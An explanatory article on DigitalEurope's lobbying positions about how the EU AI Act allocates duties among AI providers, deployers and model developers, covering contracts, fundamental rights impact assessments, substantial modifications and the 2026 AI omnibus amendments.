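# DigitalEurope on who should carry which duties under the EU AI Act

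## DigitalEurope and the AI Act's division of duties

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association that lobbies the European Union for companies that make or use digital technology. One of its main subjects is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU published in July 2024. The Act assigns duties by role. Companies that supply AI systems have one set of duties, organisations that use the systems have a lighter set, and developers of the large models that many systems are built on have their own. An AI tool often passes through several companies before it affects anyone, and each may alter it. DigitalEurope has been arguing since before the first draft of the Act about which of them should be responsible for what.

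### Members at both ends of the chain

DIGITALEUROPE represents both sellers and buyers of AI. Its position paper *AI Act trilogues* (16 October 2023) lists 105 corporations and 41 national trade associations as members. The corporations include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all develop AI models. The first three also rent out the computing power on which other companies run them. Other members include Siemens, Bosch and Airbus, which build AI into products and factories, and the financial companies ING, Banco Santander and Visa. Philips and Siemens Healthineers, which make medical equipment, and Red Hat, which sells open-source software, are also members. The model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were not members at the time.

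The membership has grown since then. In late November 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's home page listed 137 corporate members, 45 national associations and a total of more than 56,000 businesses, most of which must therefore belong through a national association. The mix looks much the same. *Ask the DG* (2026), an April presentation to members, lists people from Microsoft, Siemens and Bosch on the executive board. JPMorgan, American Express and Renault joined in 2025, according to *Approval of budget 2026* (2025), a DIGITALEUROPE memo. The only evidence that Airbus and ING are members is the 2023 list. The memo also reports that members ranked implementation of the AI Act second among their priorities, with 66 top-tier votes, behind the EU's wider package to simplify digital law, with 87.

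The influence of big technology companies on DigitalEurope's positions is disputed. *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying monitors Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, states that every Big Tech company is a member of DigitalEurope and compares the association's proposals with theirs. Euronews (2025) reported research that ranked the association among the ten biggest spenders on digital lobbying in Brussels, with a budget up by €1.2 million in two years. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) responded that such companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote and that all corporate members pay the same fee.

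The association's own figures partly support this. The budget memo values two full memberships at €110,000, against a planned income of about €10 million, so the organisation doesn't depend on any single member's fee. The board that DIGITALEUROPE (2026) announced on 1 July has ten seats for companies and ten for national associations. Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Philips and Cisco hold company seats, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta hold none. But equal votes and fees don't determine who does the drafting. One member organisation may fill up to five chair or vice-chair posts across the policy and working groups, which is easier for a firm with a large Brussels office. Still, a company that sells models and a bank that buys them have partly opposed interests in how the law divides duties, and both must be able to accept any joint position on that subject.

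### A law built on product safety

The Act is modelled on the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU rules on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that template, legislators set general safety requirements and standards bodies translate them into technical detail. The manufacturer then checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with an independent assessor (a "notified body"), and affixes the CE marking to declare that it conforms. Public authorities police the market afterwards. Most duties fall on the manufacturer because it designed the product and is usually the one able to fix it. Importers, distributors and professional users have fewer duties.

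The AI Act carries over almost every part of this, as the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, show. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. A "conformity assessment" is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. That assessment relates to an "intended purpose", the use the supplier specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

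The template suits a toy, which is finished when it leaves the factory, better than it suits software. A buyer can retrain an AI system, connect it to other software or use it for a purpose its maker never had in mind, so the Act lets the manufacturer's role pass to another company. A general-purpose model also has no single intended purpose to assess, so the Act places separate duties on model developers.

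### The legal roles and their duties

A **provider** is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for itself is a provider as well as a user.

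A **deployer** is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The 2021 proposal used the word "user" instead. A downstream company builds on, adapts or uses what another company has supplied, and may be a deployer, a provider or both.

A **high-risk AI system** is subject to the Act's strictest rules for permitted uses. One category covers systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system with a listed use can still be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially affect a decision. The other category covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such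 a product. The AI omnibus, the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed this second category. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that AI that merely assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no danger to health or safety.

A **general-purpose AI (GPAI) model** can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. The European Parliament's 2023 text used the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The Act distinguishes a model from the systems that use it, such as ChatGPT or a recruitment tool that runs on the same model. GPAI providers have documentation and other duties even if nobody uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

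For high-risk systems the main duties divide as follows.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks; control the quality of training and test data; write technical documentation and instructions; design for logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity; run a quality management system; complete the conformity assessment; affix the CE marking; register the system where the Act requires it | Assign competent people to oversee the system; inform workers if the system will affect them; in certain cases, carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment |
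| During use | Monitor performance; correct, withdraw or recall a system that does not conform; report serious incidents to the authorities | Follow the instructions; use suitable input data where it controls the data; keep logs; suspend use and alert the provider and authorities if a risk appears; tell people when the system helps decide about them |

The two columns differ in length and in the kind of duties they list. A provider has to prove things about a system's design, which requires access to its data, its tests and often its developers. A deployer mostly has to run the system properly. The main exception is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27, in which public bodies and some private deployers must consider the effects on the people concerned before first use. A deployer that becomes a provider may therefore lack the information it needs for its new duties,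 and a written agreement with its suppliers is one way to get it.

### Three ways to become the provider

A company can make that move without meaning to. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the provision, lists three events. If any one of them occurs, the law treats a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations:

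1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although the companies may allocate the obligations differently by contract.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which may be a general-purpose AI system, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

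A software firm that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications and sells it under its own brand meets the first condition, even if it doesn't change the code. An employer that configures a general office assistant to rank applicants may well meet the third. In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, though it normally still owes the new provider information and help. The omnibus rewrote the rules on that help but did not change the three conditions.

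Article 3(23) defines the second event, a substantial modification, as a change to an AI system that is already on the market or in use. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

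Whether a modification is substantial therefore does not depend on how much code changes. Retraining that the provider described in its original assessment does not count, however extensive, and neither does an unplanned security patch that leaves compliance and purpose unchanged. A small unplanned adjustment can count if it pushes the error rate past what the requirements allow. The definition also presupposes that a conformity assessment took place, which the Act requires only for high-risk systems. An ordinary chatbot has no such assessment, which is presumably why a separate rule covers changes to its purpose.

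A separate rule covers manufacturers of physical products. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a product under Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer is the provider when the system is placed on the market with the product, or later put into service, under the manufacturer's name. This matters to members such as Philips, but the rule no longer covers makers of machinery, a large group, because the omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 25, does not apply directly to Section B products, so the high-risk rules have to come through each sector's own legislation.

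### When the duties apply

GPAI providers have had to meet their duties since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to White & Case, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

Under its first version of the delay, the Commission could have brought the high-risk rules in earlier once it judged that standards and other support were ready. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates, in a separate law that could pass quickly. The legislators accepted the dates but kept the delay in one package with the other amendments.

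According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 25 is in section 3, so as of December 2026 no company has yet taken on a high-risk provider's duties by rebranding or modifying a system, and there is no enforcement record to check predictions about the rule against. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt further acts for products under Section A of Annex I. These acts may limit a range of obligations, including those in Article 25, where a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection.

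### DigitalEurope's papers

The association set out its position on the division of duties in these documents:

- June 2020: a paper from before the bill, ten months ahead of the Commission's proposal.
- 6 August 2021: an initial assessment of the proposed Act by DIGITALEUROPE (2021).
- 5 December 2022: a joint statement by DIGITALEUROPE (2022) and other organisations, as the member states prepared to adopt their common position in the Council.
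- 16 October 2023: *AI Act trilogues*, on the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.
- November 2023: DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues NTA leaders statement* (2023), a joint statement with leaders of national trade associations.
- June 2025: *Digital simplification package: Our AI recommendations*.
- 16 February 2026: *AI omnibus: a necessary pause to enable real simplification*.

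## Dividing duties between providers and deployers by contract

In its papers from 2020 to 2023, DigitalEurope repeatedly asked that companies be allowed to agree by contract which of them performs each of the Act's duties. It made this argument most fully in August 2021, a few months after the Commission published its draft.

### The argument and its main example

The draft placed most duties on the provider, as product-safety law usually does. DIGITALEUROPE objected that many of them depend on things the provider doesn't control. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

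1. A provider can manage risks and check its training data carefully, and still be unable to foresee every use of the system or the data that someone will later use to feed or retrain it.
2. The user (the "deployer" in the final Act) controls both, so in practice only the user can perform many of the obligations.
3. Some obligations need several companies in the chain to work together.
4. The draft's rule for shifting the provider role to another company doesn't solve this, especially where the supply chain is complex.
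5. Duties should therefore go to whoever can most appropriately ensure compliance, and the parties should be free to allocate them by contract.

Data quality was a leading example. Draft Article 10(3) required the data behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". DIGITALEUROPE called this almost impossible, since data that is representative for one use may not be for another, and the user will often be the better judge of that. It added that no recognised method existed for meeting the requirement, and that developers sometimes need flawed training data so that a system can handle the messy data it will encounter in use.

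Suppose a company trains a triage system for emergency departments on records from ten large city hospitals, and a rural hospital with much older patients buys it. Judging whether the training data represents those patients requires knowing who they are, which the hospital does and the company doesn't. If the hospital then retrains the system on its own records, the company may never see that data. Under DigitalEurope's approach, the sale contract could make the hospital responsible for checking that the data suits its patients.

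That seems right about who knows what, but the check requires more than the hospital's knowledge. The hospital can't compare its patients with the training data unless the company describes that data, and it may have no statistician to make the comparison. The company can also limit the problem by stating which patients the system is meant for. The example is therefore a better argument for requiring both sides to cooperate than for letting one hand the duty to the other.

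The legislators moved partway towards the association's position on substance. The final Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the intended purpose. Article 26(4) makes a deployer that controls the input data responsible for ensuring that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The rural hospital is therefore responsible for the data it enters, and the company for the data it used to train the system. But the statute sets this division, and the two parties can't change it by contract.

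The last step of the argument also combines two different principles, that a duty should go to whoever can best perform it and that it should go to whoever agrees to take it. These should lead to the same result if both sides understand what they are taking on, both can refuse, and no outsider is harmed when the duty isn't performed. The company that can do the task most cheaply will then accept it for the smallest payment. DIGITALEUROPE didn't discuss these conditions, and most objections to its proposal concern cases where they aren't met.

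### How the argument developed

The idea of the "best placed" actor came from the Commission, which proposed in its White Paper of February 2020 to put each obligation on the actors best placed to address the risk. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) restated this in its response that June. The association added freedom of contract when discussing liability, meaning who pays when something goes wrong. It argued that, outside the EU's product liability rules, companies should be free "within a framework" to negotiate their own arrangements, and that a technology provider should not be liable for a use it never agreed to or that the contract excluded.

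DIGITALEUROPE gave the example of a system that keeps learning after delivery. If it starts to produce wrong results, the cause may be the operator's data rather than the manufacturer's work. It also asked for special care with cloud services, where the supplier doesn't control what customers use them for.

It is fairly ordinary for businesses to divide losses by contract, because the division mostly affects the firms that agree to it. The 2021 paper extended this idea to regulatory duties, which are meant to benefit patients, job applicants and others who aren't parties to the contract. It did not explain why firms should have the same freedom to divide those duties.

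DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* (2022), issued with its national associations, again connected duties with liability. The Commission had by then proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which a breach of the AI Act could help a victim prove a claim for damages. Whoever held a duty would therefore face a greater risk of liability, so the association wanted a more refined division of duties, which the parties could alter "when relevant". The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025, which removed that particular link.

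In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE repeated its request for flexibility. It also praised the Parliament's rule that a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. That is a fixed statutory rule, so the association evidently wanted contracts to supplement legal roles rather than replace them altogether.

### What a contract can move

The final Act uses contracts mostly for a purpose other than dividing duties between providers and deployers. Under the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, Article 25 lets companies reallocate a provider's obligations by contract only in cases of rebranding.

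| Situation | Who has the provider's duties | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market | That company, unless a contract allocates the obligations otherwise | Reallocate the obligations |
| A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | The company that made the change | Arrange help and share costs |
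| A manufacturer sells a product under its own name with a high-risk safety component (Section A of Annex I) | The manufacturer | Arrange help and share costs |
| A supplier delivers a model, tool or component for a high-risk system | The provider of the system | Set out the supplier's help, which the Act requires in writing |
| A deployer uses a high-risk system as supplied | The original provider; the deployer keeps its own duties | Arrange help and share costs |

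A provider can still pay someone else to do the work. A bank that has become the provider of a credit-scoring system might hire its software supplier to write the technical documentation, and the supplier might promise to cover the bank's losses if the documentation is inadequate. The regulator will nevertheless pursue the bank, because the statute makes the bank responsible regardless of who the contract says will do the work or bear the losses.

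Even the rebranding exception is not entirely clear. Article 25(1)(a) preserves contracts that allocate the obligations differently, yet under Article 25(2) the original provider stops being the provider once a rebranding occurs. If firm B sells firm A's system under B's name and their contract leaves all the obligations with A, it is uncertain whether an authority must hold A responsible, or may hold B responsible and leave B to sue A. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

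Article 25(4) requires a written contract between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The contract must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the triage company builds on another firm's model, for example, the contract might cover test results, known weaknesses, notice of updates and access for testing. Some open-source suppliers are exempt. Suppliers thus give information to the company that has the duties, whereas DigitalEurope had asked for something closer to assigning the duties to the company that has the information.

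The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts. If it does, it must consider the needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge. Suppliers need to protect their secrets in the agreement, because Article 25(5), which safeguards trade secrets, refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3.

The AI omnibus made Article 25(4) stricter by adding AI models to its list of supplied items and introducing fines for breaches, as the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The fines can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

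### Weak customers and absent third parties

A large software supplier usually offers small customers standard terms that they can accept or reject but not negotiate. If contracts could move regulatory duties freely, those terms might require every customer to check the training data, keep the documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. The duties would end up with the firms least able to refuse them. A ten-person recruitment agency can't assess the training data of a CV-ranking tool it rents by the month, even if its contract says it must. DIGITALEUROPE itself described small firms in 2020 as under-resourced and often a more vulnerable part of the digital value chain.

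Regulators and the people affected aren't parties to the contract. An authority that finds a biased system needs to know quickly which company must fix it. If a confidential agreement assigns that duty, the authority first has to obtain and interpret the agreement, perhaps while each firm blames the other. A job applicant whom the system rejects never sees the agreement, and can't object if it gives the duty to a company without the staff or money to perform it.

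A private agreement normally binds only those who made it. If a provider and a deployer reallocate their duties by contract, the contract therefore only settles who bears the costs, unless the law makes it binding on the enforcing authority and others who had no say in it.

The European Parliament tried to address unequal bargaining power in Article 28a of the position it adopted in June 2023. The article covered contracts to supply tools, services, components or processes for high-risk systems. If another company unilaterally imposed an unfair term on a small or medium-sized firm or a start-up, the term would not bind the smaller firm. Unfair terms included those that shifted the Act's penalties from one party to the other or excluded a company's liability for its own gross negligence. The article did not clearly cover the sale of a finished system to a deployer, so the recruitment agency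 might have gained little from it.

Article 28a was dropped in the negotiations with the Council. The final Article 25 includes the voluntary model terms but no rule against unfair terms. A small provider can insist that its supplier agree in writing to help, but Article 25 gives it little protection if the supplier's terms are harsh.

DIGITALEUROPE's long comparison of the Parliament's and Council's texts in October 2023 did not mention Article 28a, and its papers on the Act appear to offer no direct answer to the problem of customers with little bargaining power. The closest is the 2020 remark about negotiating "within a framework", which leaves room for limits but proposes none. DIGITALEUROPE represents both suppliers and customers, so its members may have found it hard to agree on a position, though that is a guess.

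Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) take a position between the two in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. They accept that making one company primarily responsible before a system goes on sale can avoid duplicated work. After the sale, they consider rigid roles counterproductive because unforeseen harms are likely and responsibility is more diffuse. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, but they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

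Meyers and colleagues would instead require every company in the chain to share what the others need, supported by guidance, templates and possibly a way to resolve disputes. They also want the AI Office to clarify what suppliers owe, so that uncertainty doesn't discourage firms from supplying important inputs. This takes account of the association's point that knowledge is scattered, without letting a strong supplier use a contract to escape its duties.

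### The fundamental rights impact assessment

If duties should follow control over a system's use, deployers should carry some of them. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is an obvious candidate, but DigitalEurope has opposed it since 2023.

Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The banks among the association's members therefore have a direct interest in it. Before first using a system, deployers covered by the article must describe how and for how long they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and who will oversee it. They must also describe what they will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

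In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE argued that the Act already protects fundamental rights through the provider's risk assessment, and that a further fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may be irrelevant to many industrial and business-to-business systems. It also argued that the FRIA overlaps with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for risky processing of personal data. As a fallback, it asked for explicit permission to combine the two assessments.

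The claim about the provider's risk assessment is hard to reconcile with the association's earlier papers. In 2020 DIGITALEUROPE called risk assessment by both developers and deployers the best way to fit obligations to specific risks. In 2021 it argued that risks to fundamental rights vary with the use, and that the provider will often be unable to assess them. If that is true, the provider's assessment can't make the deployer's unnecessary. The point about industrial systems was stronger against the Parliament's broad draft than it is against the final Act, with its narrower group of deployers.

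The association has since concentrated on the remaining issue, duplication. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) proposed replacing fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) with data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), and dropping the notification to authorities and the AI Office's planned questionnaire. It acknowledged that a FRIA looks at the AI system as a whole and a DPIA at the processing of personal data, but argued that the two overlap in practice. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE repeated the proposal and asked for at least a common template or a single combined assessment.

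The 2025 paper also states, wrongly, that Article 27 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out FRIAs. The duty belongs to deployers, and a provider has it only if it also uses the system and falls into one of the covered groups. This was probably a drafting slip, since a footnote in the same paper refers to companies being covered as deployers. Still, the mistake makes the FRIA look like another burden on developers, when its purpose is to make the organisation using a system examine the setting in which it will operate.

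*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other civil-society groups, makes the case for the FRIA. A DPIA starts from personal data, and the groups contend that most organisations focus on data security when they carry one out. AI can also harm people through automation itself, the design of the system or data that isn't personal. The paper therefore says a FRIA should consider access to services, working conditions, imbalances of power and people's ability to challenge a result. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), by the civil-liberties group Liberties, had also called for robust FRIAs.

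A city might use AI to help decide who receives housing support. A data protection impact assessment would examine whether the city handles applicants' data lawfully and securely, and how the processing could affect them. A fundamental rights impact assessment should also cover who reviews refusals, how an applicant without internet access can complain, and what happens to children in a refused household, who may not appear in the data.

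A good DPIA could deal with much of this, and EDRi accepts that a DPIA should consider all fundamental rights. The overlap is probably greatest in credit scoring, where decisions depend on personal data. Neither side offers figures on how much of a typical FRIA would repeat a DPIA, and Article 27 won't apply until December 2027, so there is no experience to draw on.

The omnibus kept the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but changed how it relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In the 2024 text, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of Article 27's obligations. The new Article 27(4), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, instead lets a deployer cross-refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or include them in the FRIA, and the AI Office's questionnaire must allow for this. DigitalEurope got something close to its 2023 fallback, since one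 piece of work can now serve both purposes. But the deployer must still produce a FRIA, fill the gaps the DPIA leaves and notify the authority.

EDRi does not object to cross-references where the DPIA covers the same issue, but it fears that deployers will claim the DPIA covers everything and skip the rest. The wording of the questionnaire will probably largely determine whether they can.

### Logs and transparency deadlines

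In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE also asked for two changes on behalf of deployers. One was for Article 72 and the Commission's guidance to recognise that deployers may restrict or oppose the collection of data and logs. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after a sale, and often need data from deployers to do so.

The concern is legitimate, because a bank's logs can reveal confidential or security-sensitive processes. The change would also have helped providers by limiting what authorities could expect them to monitor. But it could have left people at risk from faults that become visible only when someone compares logs from many deployers. The request also conflicts with Meyers and colleagues' proposal to require everyone in the chain to share information after the sale.

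The legislators did not add a right to refuse. The new Article 72(3) replaces a binding template for monitoring plans with Commission guidance, due by 2 September 2027, which will include its own template. This partly meets DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 request that providers be free to design their own plans. The association also wanted to remove Annex IV's requirement for a detailed description of the monitoring system, but the omnibus kept it. A deployer can still try to negotiate limits on log collection in its contract, but the provider's duty to monitor the system remains.

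The other request concerned Article 50, which requires companies to be open about certain uses of AI. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, among other things. The Commission had proposed delaying the marking duty by six months for generative systems already on the market. DIGITALEUROPE asked for twelve months and wanted the delay to cover deployers' duties too. It argued that deployers depend on marking tools and on guidance that it didn't expect before mid-2026.

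This reasoning is stronger when a company's staff generate thousands of images, because the company may need the supplier's marks to keep track of which are artificial. It is weaker for a company that makes a single deepfake video, since the company knows the video is artificial and can label it without any special tool.

Article 111(4) gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, a shorter grace period than the Commission had proposed. Deployers got no grace period. The other duties in Article 50, including theirs, took effect on 2 August, as FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, told companies in its *AI Act update*.

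## When changing an AI system makes a company its provider

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, takes on the provider's legal duties, and no contract can leave them with the original supplier. DigitalEurope has accepted the basic rule since 2023 and has focused on keeping routine software updates from triggering it.

### From the 2021 draft to the Parliament's version

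In August 2021 DIGITALEUROPE called the draft rule, then Article 28, insufficient for systems with complex supply chains. It also asked for a clearer definition of "substantial modification". A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, so the association expected companies to pay for assessments repeatedly.

A hospital example in Schnurr (2026), *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, lends some support to the complaint about supply chains. One vendor's system rates patients' risk before surgery. Another vendor's system monitors them afterwards and uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, as its original assessment said it would, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor validated its alarms against the old ratings, so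 they may now work less well, even though nobody has changed that system. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so Article 25 may not move any duties, yet the risk to patients has altered.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input but are not responsible for its contents. Apple and Microsoft were also listed as DigitalEurope members in 2023, so the paper's agreement with the association isn't fully independent confirmation.

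In October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE called "commendable" the Parliament's rule that a company becomes the provider of an ordinary AI system if it turns it into a high-risk one. The rule fits the association's view that whoever controls a system should carry the duties for it, and it favours members that sell general-purpose tools. It is less favourable to members that buy such tools, since they could become providers by configuring them.

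DigitalEurope asked for one addition, a recital with examples of the help that providers of high-risk systems "may offer" to companies further down the chain. A recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law and creates no duties by itself. The legislators went further and made the original provider's help compulsory, with an exception.

### Routine updates and substantial modifications

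DigitalEurope's narrower reading of "substantial modification" appears mainly in two footnotes. The 2023 footnote concerned a procedure that the Parliament wanted for systems with a use listed in Annex III. Providers that considered such a system harmless would have had to notify the authorities, which could object within three months. DigitalEurope feared that providers would have to notify again after a software update, and asked the legislators to distinguish substantial modifications more clearly from "continuous maintenance or updates". The final Act dropped the three-month procedure, but DigitalEurope kept the request, writing in February 2026 that the concept should not capture "limited changes and updates to AI systems".

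Words like "continuous" and "limited" describe a change's frequency or size, which don't matter under the legal definition. DigitalEurope's reading therefore differs from the law when a small or regular change that the provider didn't plan for affects compliance.

Schnurr gives two examples of changes that are hard to classify. In both, a retailer ranks applicants for entry-level jobs with a high-risk system that a vendor has assessed for that use. In the first, the retailer periodically retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance across demographic groups. In the second, the retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, which changes no code or training data but might change the risks. If all "limited changes and updates" were exempt, both changes would probably avoid reassessment, even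 if the system had become less fair to older applicants.

The argument for the narrower reading is that firms may put off useful improvements if each one could require a new assessment. Schnurr shares this concern and recommends that the definition generally exclude routine changes. But Schnurr also suggests that a periodic check could be used to see whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. This would add some work for companies, but without it a provider could change a system a great deal in small steps. DigitalEurope proposes nothing similar in its papers on the Act.

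The existing rules reduce the cost that worried DigitalEurope in 2021. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, lets companies treat software updates that don't affect compliance as maintenance. After a substantial modification, a company needn't retest the parts that the change didn't affect.

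The provider can therefore avoid many reassessments by covering a wide range of future changes in its assessment, but a customer can't write that assessment. A customer that retrains the system every year remains a deployer if the provider's assessment covers annual retraining and the customer stays within the limits it sets, but may become the provider if the assessment doesn't mention retraining. Schnurr calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the burden of reassessment. DigitalEurope has asked for a clearer line between deployers and providers but hasn't proposed exactly where to draw it.

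For more detail, the February 2026 paper refers readers to DigitalEurope's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (September 2024), which concerns a law that sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. That law and the AI Act define substantial modification in much the same way. According to Schnurr, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new way to attack the product.

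The same question would work for the AI Act, but the answers may differ. Retraining a recruitment system could make it less accurate for some applicants without affecting its cybersecurity, so a rule of thumb that works for security updates can't be used to decide whether that retraining is a substantial modification.

### A text assistant that starts ranking job applicants

Suppose an employer buys a general text assistant in 2028, when the high-risk rules for recruitment apply. The vendor doesn't classify the assistant as high-risk. The employer then makes three changes to it.

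**(a) It installs a security update from the vendor.** The vendor remains the provider and the employer is a deployer. The rule on substantial modification covers only systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't apply here.

**(b) It retrains the assistant on company documents.** If staff still use the assistant for general writing and searching, the employer doesn't become its provider under Article 25, however extensive the retraining. The position is less clear if the employer also gives the assistant its own name. The employer might then count as having developed a new system and put it into service, which would make it a provider under the ordinary definition, though without the high-risk duties. A separate test determines whether it has also become the provider of a modified GPAI model.

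**(c) It sets the assistant to rank job applicants.** The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it writes no new code, because it has changed the assistant's purpose and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that connects a general chat system to a tool for filtering CVs. The employer must complete a conformity assessment before using the system, and it also has a deployer's duties. The vendor is no longer the provider of the employer's version but remains the provider of other versions.

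The difficult cases lie between (b) and (c). For example, a recruiter might paste forty CVs into a system that nobody has configured for the task and ask it to compare the candidates' skills. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider has written about it, so one recruiter's habit doesn't obviously change it. Yet an employer that knows about the habit and relies on the results shouldn't be able to avoid a provider's duties by never writing the new purpose down.

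The exemption for preparatory tasks might cover a plain summary of each CV, but not if the system profiles people, and comparing candidates' abilities may well count as profiling. Many ordinary offices would become providers of high-risk systems if the threshold for becoming a provider were low. A high threshold would let employers do informally, without an assessment, what they would need one to do openly.

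AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make this harder. If a manager asks an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent may rank the applicants as one step in the task, although neither the vendor nor the employer chose that use. Schnurr finds the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such cases, because the rule depends on someone deliberately deciding what the system is for.

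After step (c), changes like those in (a) and (b) can have legal consequences. If the employer retrains the ranking system, it must check whether its own assessment covered the change. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer version that ranks applicants quite differently. Article 25 applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, so on a literal reading the vendor could become the provider of a recruitment tool it doesn't know about. The text doesn't exclude this result, though it seems unlikely to be intended, and the vendor could reply that it changed only its own general product.

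The vendor may have no way of knowing about the ranking tool. As Schnurr notes, the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a vendor with many customers can hardly monitor everything they build.

### The original provider's duty to help

At step (c) the employer needs information that only the vendor has, such as how it trained and tested the assistant. Article 25(2) covers this situation. The AI omnibus kept that article's general duty, made it more specific and expanded the wording of its exception, as the consolidated text from the AI Act Service Desk shows.

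| | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Cooperate closely; supply necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other help | Unchanged in substance |
| Specific help | None listed | Where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance; known limitations and failure modes; targeted technical access, including for testing and validation |
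| Exception if the provider has clearly ruled out a change to high-risk use | The paragraph doesn't apply, so the provider has no obligation "to hand over the documentation" | The paragraph doesn't apply, so the provider has no obligation "to cooperate with the new providers and hand over the documentation" |

The list of specific kinds of help is the more important change. In June, Schnurr wrote that the scope of the duty under the old text was unsettled, and wanted guidance on which documents and what access a new provider could expect. The omnibus settles part of this in the law itself. For example, an employer can now ask for known failure modes without first having to argue that they are "necessary information".

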